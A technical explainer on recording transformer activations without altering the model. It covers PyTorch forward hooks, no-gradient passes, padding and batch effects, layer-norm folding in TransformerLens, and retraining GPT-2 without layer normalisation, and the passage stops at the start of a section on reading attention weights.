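# Reading a trained network without changing it: forward hooks, no-gradient passes and the choices that still alter the results

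## Forward passes, activations and what read-only means

Interpretability research on neural networks studies how a trained model turns an input into an output. The model consists of weights, which are numbers set by training, and a program that combines them with the input. A forward pass is one run of this program from input to output, and activations are the numbers it computes along the way. Some researchers change the weights to see what happens, but many others leave them unchanged, run the model on chosen texts, record some of the activations and analyse them afterwards. They usually record activations with forward hooks, which are functions that the software calls whenever a chosen part of the network has computed its output. They also usually run forward passes without the bookkeeping for gradients, which are the quantities that training uses to adjust weights. People call this work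 read-only, but the label covers several guarantees, and a study can meet one while breaking another.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, names the transformer as the field's main subject of study. The transformer is the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### One text through a small transformer

The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI, has 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It represents each token with 768 numbers and can process up to 1,024 tokens at a time, according to the *GPT-2* page in the documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers software library.

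A tokeniser splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. In one vocabulary, "Hello world" becomes 15496 and 995. Adding a space before "Hello" changes the first number to 18435, so two texts that look the same to a reader can be different inputs.

For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers, the token's embedding. To mark word order, it adds a second vector, which it looks up by position index (0 for "Hello" and 1 for "world"). The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a channel that all layers use to communicate and that does no processing itself.

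Each layer has two modules, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). If h is the stream that enters the layer, then the layer computes

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and h″ enters the next layer. Because both steps add, the stream after layer 12 equals the embedding plus 24 module outputs. The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each module uses it.

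The MLP works on each position separately, so only attention moves information between tokens. GPT-2 has 12 attention heads per layer. Each head multiplies the stream at every position by three weight matrices to get three vectors of 64 numbers: a query, a key and a value. For "world", the head takes the dot product of that token's query with each available key, divides by 8 (the square root of 64) and applies the softmax function, which turns the results into positive shares that sum to 1. It then averages the values, weighted by those shares, multiplies the average by a fourth matrix and adds the result to the stream. These shares are called attention weights, but they are activations, because the model computes them afresh for every input.

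A causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In "Hello world", "Hello" therefore puts all its attention weight on itself, while "world" divides its weight between the two tokens. So nothing the model computes at "Hello", in any layer, depends on "world".

After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by a matrix that yields one score for every entry in the vocabulary, as described in *VISIT* (2023), a paper on information flow in transformers. These 50,257 scores are the logits, and softmax turns them into probabilities for the next token. The logits at "Hello" score candidates for the second token, which the text already supplies, and the logits at "world" score candidates for a third.

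### Batches, prefill and decoding

Researchers usually run texts in batches because graphics processors are much faster when they handle several together. A batch has to fit in a rectangular array, so if "Hello world" (two tokens) shares a batch with a text of five tokens, it needs three filler tokens, called padding. An attention mask marks real tokens with 1 and padding with 0, so the mask for "Hello world" is 1 1 0 0 0 when the padding is on the right. Hugging Face's *Glossary* gives a similar example with texts of 8 and 19 tokens, in which the shorter text gets 11 padding tokens.

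For the batch of two texts, GPT-2 produces arrays (tensors, in the software's vocabulary) of these shapes:

| Array | Dimensions | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers, attention mask, position indices | texts × tokens | 2 × 5 each |
| Residual stream at one depth | texts × tokens × width | 2 × 5 × 768 |
| Attention weights in one layer | texts × heads × tokens × tokens | 2 × 12 × 5 × 5 |
| Keys, or values, in one layer | texts × heads × tokens × numbers per head | 2 × 12 × 5 × 64 |
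| Logits | texts × tokens × vocabulary | 2 × 5 × 50,257 |

The library can return the residual stream at 13 depths, once after the embedding and once per layer, which makes 99,840 numbers for two very short texts. Three of the ten positions are padding. The attention mask stops the real tokens from attending to them, but the model still computes vectors for them, and averaging over all positions would wrongly include those vectors.

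Generating text takes more than one pass. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, uses the prompt "Time flies" as an example. The prefill pass processes both prompt tokens together, and the logits at "flies" lead to the next token, say "fast". Decoding then adds one token per pass. The first decoding pass could process all of "Time flies fast" again, but it usually takes only "fast" as input, because the software stored the keys and values of "Time" and "flies" in a key-value cache during prefill. The causal mask prevents these keys and values from depending on later tokens, so recomputing them would give the same numbers in exact arithmetic.

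With the cache, the second pass yields a residual stream to record at only one position instead of three. The attention mask still has to cover all three tokens, as Hugging Face notes for people who write their own generation loops, and "fast" still needs position index 2 even though it is the only token in the input.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on recorded activations to predict a property of the input or the output. Barez and colleagues count probes among the most widely used tools in the field. The simplest kind, logistic regression, takes the 768 numbers h at one position and depth, computes w·h + b, and predicts that the property is present if the result is positive. Training the probe sets the 768 numbers in w and the single number b, and does not change the model.

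Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, trained probes of this kind, and slightly larger ones, on three language models with roughly 4 to 8 billion weights. One task was to tell spam text messages from ordinary ones. Khatri recorded the residual stream after four different layers, at the last prompt token (prefill) and at the 5th, 10th and 20th generated tokens (decoding). Accuracy on the spam task was between 91 and 99 per cent, depending on the probe and the position. Running a probe takes little extra computation because the model computes these activations anyway. Khatri notes that companies now use probes in live systems to watch for misuse.

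Recording and analysis are usually separate jobs. Jumelet (2020) built this separation into *diagNNose*, an early software library for this work. A researcher extracts the activations once, stores them on disk, and can then adjust the experiments without running the model again. This saves a great deal of computing, but any flaw in the recording carries over into every analysis that uses it.

Jumelet also warns that a probe may reach high accuracy on a property the model does not actively encode. A common control is to train a second probe on random labels and measure its accuracy. This control does not check the recording itself, so if the activations come from the wrong run, even a careful probe with a good control will accurately describe the wrong run.

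### Three conditions

Someone who calls an analysis read-only may mean any of the following.

1. Unchanged state: everything the model object stores is the same after the analysis as before.
2. Unchanged output: the model gives the same output with the recording on as with it off.
3. Matching run: the recorded run is the same, in the respects that matter, as the run the researcher wants to explain.

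Unchanged state is the easiest to check, because one can copy the stored numbers before the run and compare them afterwards. It requires slightly more than fixed weights. Batch-normalisation layers, which some networks contain, keep running averages of their inputs and in training mode update them on every forward pass, even if no weights are being trained. A key-value cache is also state for as long as the software keeps it.

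A model's output can change even when its stored state does not. Suppose a researcher records the residual stream after layer 6 of GPT-2 for a probe. Probes often work better on standardised inputs, so the recording function subtracts from each of the 768 numbers its mean over the training texts and divides by its standard deviation. By mistake, it does this in place, on the array that layer 7 is about to use, instead of on a copy. Layers 7 to 12 then process altered values, and the logits change. The weights are unchanged, and the model works exactly as before once the recording is turned off. The error is harder to spot because recordings from layers 1 to 5 of the same pass are still correct.

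Comparing the logits with recording on and off would catch that mistake, but not a mismatch between runs, because both sides of the comparison share the same set-up. For example, suppose the three fillers are placed to the left of "Hello world" and the software takes position indices from the columns of the array. "Hello" then has index 3 and "world" index 4, instead of 0 and 1. The model adds the vectors for those positions to the embeddings, so it starts from different numbers than it does for "Hello world" alone. Recording changes neither the state nor the output, but a researcher who wanted to explain how the model treats the unpadded text would have saved activations from a different input. Hugging Face advises users to pad GPT-2 on the right for this reason.

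In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and ran each one under different settings, keeping the weights and text fixed. In the left-padded classifiers built on GPT-2, changing the amount of padding changed the predicted label in about one in five comparisons.

Kasa and colleagues split a pass into two stages, which helps in thinking about mismatched runs. The software first prepares the input (token numbers, mask, position indices and padding), then runs the model on it. A structural change alters the prepared input, as left padding did. A numerical change alters only how the computer rounds or orders the arithmetic. Batch size is the usual example, since the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can depend on how many texts it handles at once. Khatri found that in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size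 changed the first generated token for 2.1 per cent of texts. In those cases, the two runs process different text from that token on, which changes their activations much more than rounding does.

Which run in such a pair is correct depends on what the researcher wants to explain. If that is a deployed system that pads on the left and computes in bfloat16, the run with those settings is the target, and a recording of a single text at full precision is the mismatch. The third condition can therefore be applied only after the researcher has chosen the run to explain and decided how closely the recording must match it. Small differences that would flip an individual prediction near the boundary between two labels can have little effect on an average over thousands of texts.

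### Reading, overwriting and editing

The standardising function in the GPT-2 example accidentally overwrote activations during a pass, which many researchers do deliberately to find out how the later layers respond. Barez and colleagues describe work on refusal, in which a single direction in the residual stream can steer a model towards or away from declining a request. If φ is that direction, reading means computing φ·h, which measures how strongly the direction is present in the activation h, and leaving h unchanged. Overwriting means replacing h with h + αφ, where the number α sets the strength, so that every later layer works on the new vector. In a related method, activation patching, the researcher replaces h with an activation from a different input. Editing the weights affects every later pass on every text until someone restores them.

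A study that overwrites activations is not read-only, because it deliberately changes the computation the model would otherwise have carried out. Such studies often describe their model as frozen, which is correct in the sense that the weights stay fixed.

Overwriting activations may leave altered values in the key-value cache. If a researcher overwrites the residual stream at layer 6 during prefill, layers 7 to 12 compute their keys and values from the altered stream, and the software stores them. Every later decoding pass uses those stored values, even after the researcher removes the overwriting function. To restore the model's original behavior on that text, the researcher also has to discard the cache and run the prompt again.

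## Arguments for leaving the weights alone, and for changing them

The simplest reason to leave a model's weights alone is that the findings then describe the original model, the one people use. If a deployed assistant refuses a harmless request, the weights that produced the refusal are the ones to study. Even a little further training can change how a model works inside. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 Medium for 500 more steps on ordinary web text, after which three neurons that help set the model's confidence had much less effect on its predictions.

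Publishing a checkpoint, a file of saved weights, also makes results easier to reproduce, whether or not anyone has changed the weights, because others can download the same file and run the same texts through it. Baroni and colleagues, for example, released altered versions of GPT-2. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) used these as a baseline for their own altered models in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*.

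Leaving the weights fixed also saves computation. Nobody has to retrain the model, and a probe can use activations that the model computes anyway, as Khatri pointed out. Applying a linear probe to one vector in GPT-2 Small takes 768 multiplications, while running the model on one token takes more than 100 million. The saving disappears if the probe was trained on data from an altered copy of the model, because that copy would then have to run alongside the deployed one.

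### One loaded model for many users

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) report in *NNsight and NDIF* that loading a model with 530 billion parameters takes about a terabyte of graphics memory. They looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6 per cent of those published since February 2023 studied models scoring below 40 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They suspect that engineering difficulties are part of the reason, because much stronger open models were available by then.

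The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a service that keeps one copy of each hosted model loaded and lets many researchers use it. Researchers write their experiments with a library called NNsight, which first turns the code into a graph of operations specifying which activations to read from the model and which, if any, to write back. The server combines this graph with the model's forward pass and returns only the results the researcher asked to save. The graph applies only to that request, so the next user gets the original computation. Users also work with a copy of the stored parameters and have no direct access to the originals.

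Anthropic's internal tool Garçon, by contrast, lets researchers run arbitrary code on a model. That makes it unsafe to share an instance, so each researcher needs their own.

To measure the benefit, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters on NDIF and on their own computing node. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size on their own node but was negligible on NDIF, where the model was already in memory. Sending requests to the server added a roughly constant delay, so NDIF was faster only for models of about 3 billion parameters or more. The benchmarks did not test whether the design keeps users' experiments apart.

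This kind of sharing works because most experiments need the same weights. A researcher who wants a fine-tuned version needs another set of weights, and if enough researchers asked for one, the service would again have to host a separate model for each user. Researchers also can't use NDIF to study models whose owners keep the weights secret.

### Rewriting weights while keeping the predictions

Some changes to a model's weights don't affect its predictions. For a long time, TransformerLens, an interpretability library created by Neel Nanda, made several such changes by default when loading a model. These changes rely on how layer normalisation works.

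Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector, divides by the standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned scale w and adds a learned offset b. The next module multiplies the result by a weight matrix W and adds a bias B. The last two steps of layer normalisation and the module's operation are both affine, so one can merge them into a single weight matrix and bias.

Suppose the residual stream has four entries instead of 768, and at some token they are (2, 6, 6, 2). The mean is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so the first two steps give (−1, 1, 1, −1). Let the learned scale be (2, 1, 3, 1) and the offset (0, 1, 0, 2). The output of layer normalisation is then (−2, 2, 3, 1). If one neuron in the next module has weights (1, 2, 1, 1) and bias 1, it receives

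−2 + 4 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7.

To fold the layer norm, multiply each of the neuron's weights by the matching scale, which gives (2, 2, 3, 1), and add the offset's contribution (0 + 2 + 0 + 2 = 4) to the bias, which becomes 5. Layer normalisation now stops after the first two steps, and the neuron receives

−2 + 2 + 3 − 1 + 5 = 7.

The same holds for any input. If n is the normalised vector, then (n·w + b)W + B equals n(w·W) + (bW + B), where w·W is W with each row scaled by the matching entry of w. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* page gives these formulas.

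Layer normalisation first subtracts the mean, so (2, 6, 6, 2) and (−2, 2, 2, −2) lead to exactly the same result. Centring therefore alters the embeddings and every matrix and bias that adds to the stream so that each contribution, and hence the whole stream, has a mean of zero. The first module receives the same normalised input as before, so its output changes only in its mean, which the next layer normalisation would have removed anyway. The same holds for every later layer, up to the logits.

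TransformerLens treats the logits in a similar way. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so (3, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0) give the same probabilities. The library therefore shifts the final matrix to make the logits average zero. It also moves the constant part of each attention head's values into the layer's output bias. This is possible because attention weights sum to 1, so averaging leaves a constant in the values unchanged.

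In exact arithmetic, the full processing has these effects on what a researcher would record from GPT-2:

| Activation | After folding and centring |
|---|---|
| Output of layer normalisation | Changes: no learned scale or offset |
| Residual stream and module outputs | Change: each vector loses its mean |
| Queries, keys and attention weights | Same |
| Values | Change: lose their constant part |
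| Inputs to MLP neurons | Same |
| Logits | Change: all scores at a position shift by the same amount |
| Probabilities | Same |

The case for changing the weights is that raw activations contain parts that have no effect on the model's behavior. In the example, centring reduces the length of the stream vector from about 8.9 to 4, and none of the lost length could have affected a prediction. Direct logit attribution multiplies a module's output by the final matrix to see which tokens the module favours. A module that adds 5 to every logit seems to support every token strongly, but it changes no probability. After centring, its contribution is zero. A note in the project's repository, *further comments*, adds that it never makes sense to treat the learned scale and the matrix after it as separate objects. For these analyses, the rewritten weights arguably describe the trained model better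 than the original ones do.

However, results obtained on one version may not hold on the other. For example, a probe with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) and no bias predicts that a property is present if the first entry of the stream is positive. If that entry is 2 in the raw stream and −2 in the centred stream, the prediction changes from yes to no, although the model assigns the same next-token probabilities in both cases. Only a probe whose weights sum to zero is sure to give the same answer on both streams.

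The equivalence also has limits. Many models use RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean, so the argument for centring the stream does not apply to them. Folding the scale still works, but the documentation says to switch off the centring of the folded weights. Rounding also matters, especially in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of several MLPs. A tiny error can change which MLPs the model selects, and this may make the outputs differ much more. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* page reports that in half-precision tests on one such model, Mixtral, the errors in the logits had a standard deviation of about 0.002. The page recommends skipping the weight processing for these models.

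TransformerLens no longer processes weights by default, a change Larson (2026) announced in *TransformerLens 3.0* on 17 April 2026. Earlier versions had their own implementation of the transformer, and developers had to adapt each new kind of model to fit it. This took a lot of work, support for new models lagged behind the field, and any difference from Hugging Face's version could cause bugs. Version 3 keeps Hugging Face's implementation and attaches its recording points to it. It supports 48 architectures, whereas version 2 launched with about two dozen model families.

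By default, logits and activations now match Hugging Face's. Larson's reasons concern maintenance and fidelity to the original code, not whether raw weights are easier to interpret. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* page still tells users to switch the processing on for direct logit attribution and warns that raw weights give wrong attributions.

Someone who moves an old project to the new version therefore has to check which weights it used. A probe trained on centred activations could fail without an error message when it receives raw ones. Switching on the old processing changes the stored weights in place, and undoing it requires reloading the model. The predictions stay the same, but the analysis no longer meets the unchanged-state condition for being read-only.

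### Retraining to get a simpler model

Folding cannot remove the division by the standard deviation. The standard deviation depends on the whole stream, so one module's effect on the logits depends on what all the others have added. Suppose the final stream is (−2, 2, 2, −2) and one module contributed (−1, 1, 1, −1) of it. Direct logit attribution divides this contribution by the full stream's standard deviation, which is 2, and attributes half of the normalised vector to the module. But without the module, the stream would be (−1, 1, 1, −1), with a standard deviation of 1 and the same normalised vector, so the module's true direct effect is zero.

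These errors are large in practice. Baroni and colleagues compared the attribution for each attention head in GPT-2 Small with the change in the logits when they subtracted the head's output from the final stream. On average, the attribution was off by about 49 per cent of the size of the true effect.

Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, replaced the standard deviation that GPT-2's layer normalisation computes for each token with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the model. Its cross-entropy loss, which measures how little probability it gives to the correct next token, either stayed far above 20 or became undefined (NaN). Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of only 10.8. So he changed one layer normalisation at a time and trained the model briefly after each step to let it recover. The first token and end-of-text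 markers needed a separate constant for most of the process, because their standard deviations are much larger.

Most of his models took about 500 million tokens of training and two hours on a single A100 graphics processor. For a model this small, the time and compute needed are not much of an objection to retraining.

The best version without layer normalisation had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, compared with 2.966 for a model that had the same amount of extra training but kept its layer normalisation. The original GPT-2 did worse than both, at 3.095, but the comparison is unfair because it had no extra training on this data. On The Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.900 without layer normalisation and 2.850 with it. A difference of 0.05 means the model gives the correct token about 5 per cent less probability, on geometric average. Heimersheim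 estimates that this is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. Larger models needed a lot of compute-intensive tuning of the training settings. Kanavalau and colleagues then found a smoother way to remove the division. Their layers mix normal layer normalisation with a fixed rescaling, and a single number, the gate, gradually moves all the selected layers from the normalisation to the rescaling. The table compares losses on OpenWebText, where lower is better.

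| GPT-2 size | Extra training, layer norm kept | Removed one at a time (Baroni and colleagues) | Gate, final layer norm kept (Kanavalau and colleagues) | Gate, all removed (Kanavalau and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.0126 | 3.0797 | 3.0584 | 3.0685 |
| Medium | 2.7390 | 2.7642 | 2.7550 | 2.7715 |
| Large | 2.6240 | 2.6384 | 2.6277 | 2.6230 |
| XL | 2.4799 | 2.5052 | 2.5144 | 2.5305 |

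The penalty is small throughout, but an average over ordinary web text can hide rare failures. On The Pile, the XL model from Baroni and colleagues had a median loss of 1.09, close to the original model's 1.01, but its mean loss was 130 because it was confidently wrong on a few sequences. Kanavalau and colleagues' fully converted XL model had a mean loss of 2.65 on the same data.

A similar loss also does not guarantee similar internals. In the ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the residual stream at the first token grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times that of other tokens. In the version without layer normalisation, it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that give the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention fell from 55 to 45 per cent. The three confidence neurons no longer affected the loss, and the model became overconfident.

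Kanavalau and colleagues offer a likely explanation for the overconfidence. Once the correct token has the highest logit, scaling up all the logits reduces the loss further. The final layer normalisation prevents the model from doing this by lengthening the residual stream. Their most stable version therefore keeps that normalisation, which makes it less useful for direct logit attribution, where the final division causes the error.

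Whether a finding also holds for the original model therefore depends on the finding. Someone who studied calibration or attention to the first token in the altered model would draw wrong conclusions about GPT-2. For other mechanisms, Heimersheim says that nobody knows whether findings would transfer, though he sees some encouraging signs. His main aim is to understand any one capable language model completely, and the altered GPT-2 suits that purpose as well as the original. Baroni and colleagues consider the internals similar enough for their models to serve as stand-ins, with caution. A researcher can use one to form a hypothesis with little effort, but has to test it on the original before claiming that it holds there.

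Removing layer normalisation also helped less than many had hoped. It made direct logit attribution exact, but it did not make attribution patching more accurate. Attribution patching is a fast approximation that uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching, and interpretability researchers had often blamed layer normalisation for its errors.

Other projects simplify different parts of the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes each attention head use far fewer tokens while keeping the original pretraining loss. Each task then uses only a few heads and connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) covers models in which most connections are absent. Barez and colleagues report that training such models produces much smaller circuits but is unstable and hard to scale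 up. In both cases, the simpler mechanism is partly a product of the added training, so finding it does not show that an ordinary model with the same loss works that way.

### Correlation and causes

A common objection to read-only analysis is that it shows only correlation. A probe may detect a property in the activations that no later layer uses.

Centring is one example. Every module in GPT-2 removes the mean of the residual stream before using it, and so does the final step that computes the logits, so the mean cannot affect anything the model does. But a probe whose 768 weights are all equal measures this mean. If the mean were higher for spam than for other messages, the probe could detect spam accurately from a quantity the model does not use. Better controls on the probe would not reveal this, because the correlation would be real.

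A researcher can test whether the model uses the mean of the residual stream's entries by changing the activation. If adding the same number to all 768 entries leaves the logits the same, the model does not use the mean. Causal claims need tests like this one, which can be run without changing the weights.

Activation patching is a more common test. Take the prompts "Mary gave John a book, so John thanked" and "Anna gave John a book, so John thanked". The researcher runs the first prompt and saves the residual stream at one layer and position, then runs the second prompt with the saved vector in place of its own. If f is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "Anna", the effect is

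Δ = f(second prompt with the saved vector) − f(second prompt).

A large positive Δ shows that later layers used information about the name from that point. Both passes use the same weights.

Researchers often combine reading with overwriting. *Penzai + Treescope* (Johnson, 2024) describes a tutorial on Gemma 7B, an open model from Google. The tutorial uses attention patterns to find candidate induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. It then disables and patches those heads to confirm that they cause the copying. Penzai, the library used in the tutorial, inserts new layers into a copy of the model, so the original stays intact. Researchers can also intervene on NDIF's shared models. In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues set three neurons in Llama 3.1 8B to 10 while it processed "The truth is the", which changed the meaning of its continuation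 from truth to lie.

The objection is a good reason not to rely on reading alone, but it is not a reason to change the weights. Overwriting an activation can also mislead, because the new value may be one that the model rarely or never produces. Setting a neuron to 10 shows how the model reacts to that value, but this may be little evidence of what the neuron does on ordinary text. Patching in an activation from a similar prompt reduces this problem, although the combination of old and new activations can still be unusual.

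Researchers can study what a model relies on now without changing its weights, but they have to retrain it to find out whether it could learn to work without those things. When Heimersheim fixed all the standard deviations in GPT-2 at once, the model stopped working, which suggests that it depends on computing them. After gradual retraining, it worked almost as well without computing them.

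## How forward hooks and no-gradient passes work

Researchers usually use forward hooks both to read activations and to overwrite them. In PyTorch, the software library used for most of this work, a single symbol in the hook's code can determine whether the hook records a layer's activations or changes them. Turning off gradients does not prevent accidental changes, because it only stops PyTorch from storing the information it needs to compute gradients.

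### What happens when a module runs

PyTorch programs build networks out of modules. Each GPT-2 layer is a module, and so are the attention block and the MLP inside it. Whoever writes a module defines a function called `forward`, which computes the output from the input. Other code normally calls the module itself, as in `layer(h)`, and PyTorch then runs a wrapper function, `__call__`, around `forward`. Hooks depend on this wrapper, according to *PyTorch hooks Part 2*, a guide on the PyTorch developers' forum. It works in this order:

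1. Run any pre-hooks, which receive the module's inputs before `forward` does. If a pre-hook returns a value, that value replaces the inputs.
2. If the module has backward hooks, which run when PyTorch computes gradients, prepare the inputs so that PyTorch can capture their gradients later.
3. Run `forward`.
4. Prepare the outputs for backward hooks in the same way.
5. Run the forward hooks one after another. If a hook returns anything other than `None`, Python's marker for "no value", the returned value replaces the output.

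The code that called the module receives the output as it stands after step 5. Code that calls `layer.forward(h)` directly runs only step 3, so the hooks on that layer never run, and no error appears.

A forward hook receives the module, its inputs and its output. According to PyTorch's page on *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, the inputs include only positional arguments by default, meaning those passed without a name. Hugging Face's code for Llama passes the normalised stream to the attention module as a named argument, so an ordinary hook on that module receives no inputs. The option `with_kwargs=True` adds the named arguments.

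If a module has several forward hooks, each one receives the output as the previous hook left it, so a recording hook that runs after an overwriting hook saves the replacement value. PyTorch runs hooks in the order the researcher attached them, but `prepend=True` moves a new hook to the front, according to PyTorch's description of the method, as reprinted by Deepchecks, a library for testing models. Hooks attached to all modules at once run before any hooks attached to a single module.

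### Recording one layer

This code records GPT-2's residual stream after layer 6:

```python
import torch                                                    # 1
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer    # 2
tokenizer = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained("gpt2")               # 3
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("gpt2").eval()     # 4
saved = []                                                      # 5
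def record(module, inputs, output):                             # 6
    h = output[0] if isinstance(output, tuple) else output      # 7
    saved.append(h.detach().clone())                            # 8
handle = model.transformer.h[5].register_forward_hook(record)   # 9
with torch.no_grad():                                           # 10
    model(**tokenizer("Hello world", return_tensors="pt"))      # 11
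handle.remove()                                                 # 12
```

Lines 1 and 2 load the libraries. Lines 3 and 4 load the tokeniser and model, and put the model in evaluation mode. Line 5 makes an empty list for the results.

Lines 6 to 8 define the hook. Line 7 is needed because a layer's output can be either a plain tensor or a tuple whose first item is the stream. Using `output[0]` in both cases would be wrong because on a plain tensor it selects the first text in the batch. In line 8, `detach` cuts the tensor's link to any gradient records and `clone` copies its numbers to new memory. The function has no `return` statement, so Python returns `None` and the model's output doesn't change.

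Line 9 attaches the hook to the sixth layer, which has index 5 because Python counts from zero. PyTorch returns an object called a handle. Lines 10 and 11 tokenise "Hello world" and run the model without gradient tracking, and line 12 uses the handle to remove the hook. The list now holds one tensor of shape 1 × 2 × 768.

If line 11 fails with an error, Python never reaches line 12 and the hook stays attached for later runs. Putting the removal in a `finally` block prevents this, because Python runs that block even after an error.

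Recent versions of Hugging Face's Transformers library also use hooks to collect the stream at every depth when a user sets `output_hidden_states=True`. A model's code lists which kind of module produces which result, and the library attaches hooks to those modules (documented in *model output tracing*).

### When a recording hook changes the model

Suppose a researcher keeps activations in a dictionary called `cache` and writes the hook in one line:

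```python
lambda module, inputs, output: cache.setdefault("layer 6", output)
```

`setdefault` stores the output under the name "layer 6" if that name is unused, then returns whatever the dictionary holds under it. A one-line function like this returns that result, so the hook returns a value. For the first text, the value is the output the hook received, and nothing changes. For the second text, it is the first text's activations, and layers 7 to 12 process those. If both texts have the same number of tokens, this accidental activation patching raises no error, and the logits for the second text are exactly those of the first.

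In early versions of PyTorch, this mistake would have stopped the program. According to the documentation quoted by a forum user in *Why not modify forward hook output?*, a hook "should not modify the input or output". Another user noticed in *Modify output forward hooks* that the documentation for version 1.1.0 already allowed a hook to modify the output, but the source code still raised an error if a hook returned anything. PyTorch's *add mutation support for forward_pre_hook and forward_hook (#22285)* removed the restriction so that developers could insert functions around `forward` that convert numbers to and from a less precise format. The change made interventions easy to write, but people who only wanted to read the output lost the error that would have caught this mistake.

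The old rule never prevented in-place edits, such as the accidental standardising of layer 6's output described earlier. In Python, `output = output / 2` creates a new tensor, while `output /= 2` writes the new numbers into the existing tensor. The table shows what happens to a stream vector of (2, 6, 6, 2), where `saved` is a list as before.

| Code in the hook | Saved | Next layer receives |
|---|---|---|
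| `saved.append(output.clone())` | (2, 6, 6, 2) | (2, 6, 6, 2) |
| `output = output / 2`, then `saved.append(output)` | (1, 3, 3, 1) | (2, 6, 6, 2) |
| `output /= 2`, then `saved.append(output)` | (1, 3, 3, 1) | (1, 3, 3, 1) |
| `return output / 2` | nothing | (1, 3, 3, 1) |

### Copies and references

A hook can also record the wrong values without affecting the model. `saved.append(output)` without `clone` saves a reference to the tensor the model is using, not a copy. If later code adds the attention output (1, 0, 0, 1) to the stream in place, the saved vector changes from (2, 6, 6, 2) to (3, 6, 6, 3). The researcher then has the stream from a later point than the one on the label. Comparing the model's logits with recording on and off would not reveal the error, because the logits are correct.

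Several common operations can return a tensor that shares memory with the original, even though they look like copies. `detach` always does this. `.cpu()` copies a tensor from a graphics processor to ordinary memory, but if the tensor is already there, it returns the same tensor. A script that relies on `.cpu()` to make a copy can therefore record correct values on a server with a graphics processor but wrong ones on a laptop without one. Selecting the last token with `output[:, -1]` also shares memory with the full tensor, so saving the result keeps the full tensor in memory. For a text of 1,024 tokens in GPT-2, the full tensor takes up about 3 megabytes, while the last token's vector needs only about 3 kilobytes. Over 10,000 texts, that is 31 gigabytes instead of 31 megabytes.

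During training, PyTorch partly guards against overwritten tensors. Every tensor has a version counter that goes up with each in-place edit. If PyTorch has saved a tensor for computing gradients and the counter has gone up by the time it needs the tensor again, it raises an error, according to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*. In a no-gradient pass, PyTorch saves nothing for gradients, so it never makes this check. A researcher who has to keep references can check manually by recording the counter (`output._version`) in the hook and comparing it with its value after the pass.

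### Editing the input after `forward` has run

According to an older version of the PyTorch page on forward hooks, a hook may edit the module's input in place, but this will have no effect on `forward`, which has already finished. The current version omits this remark. The remark is correct about the module's own `forward` function, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the edit has no effect on the model.

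In a GPT-2 layer, the skip connection adds the attention output to the incoming stream h. The layer normalisation before attention receives the same tensor h. If h is (2, 6, 6, 2) and attention outputs (1, 0, 0, 1), the sum should be (3, 6, 6, 3).

If a forward hook on the layer normalisation sets the first entry of the input to 0 in place, the normalisation has already computed its output, so attention receives the correct values and still outputs (1, 0, 0, 1). But the addition uses the edited tensor, now (0, 6, 6, 2). The sum is therefore (1, 6, 6, 3), and this affects the input to every later module. Any saved reference to the previous layer's output also shows the edit, because it points to the same tensor.

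Some modules return their input tensor as their output. PyTorch's `Identity` module does this, so a hook that edits the input in place also edits the output. This matters in practice because TransformerLens uses `Identity` modules as its recording points.

### What hooks miss

Hooks give access only to the inputs and outputs of modules. The addition in a skip connection is an ordinary plus sign in the layer's code, so a hook can't capture its result there. To read GPT-2's residual stream between attention and the MLP, a researcher can put a pre-hook on the layer's second layer normalisation, which receives the sum as its input.

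Some activations have no such neighbour. The attention weights inside a layer come from a softmax that many implementations call as a plain function, and the fastest implementations never produce the weights as a complete array, so a hook can't read them. These implementations use fused kernels, which are graphics-processor programs that carry out several operations in one go without writing the intermediate results to main memory. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that FlashAttention-2, for example, splits the computation into small blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory. For a text of 1,024 tokens, GPT-2 has about 12.6 million attention weights per layer, and much of the speed-up comes from not building that array.

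Compiling a model can also interfere with hooks. A tool such as `torch.compile` translates the model's Python code into faster kernels before running it. A hook attached after compilation may never run, and one that does run may change how the compiler divides the work. It is safer to record from the uncompiled model and check its logits against those of the compiled one.

### Reading attention weights

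Users of Hugging Face's library can request attention weights with `output_attentions=True`, but in some versions this also changes how the model computes attention.

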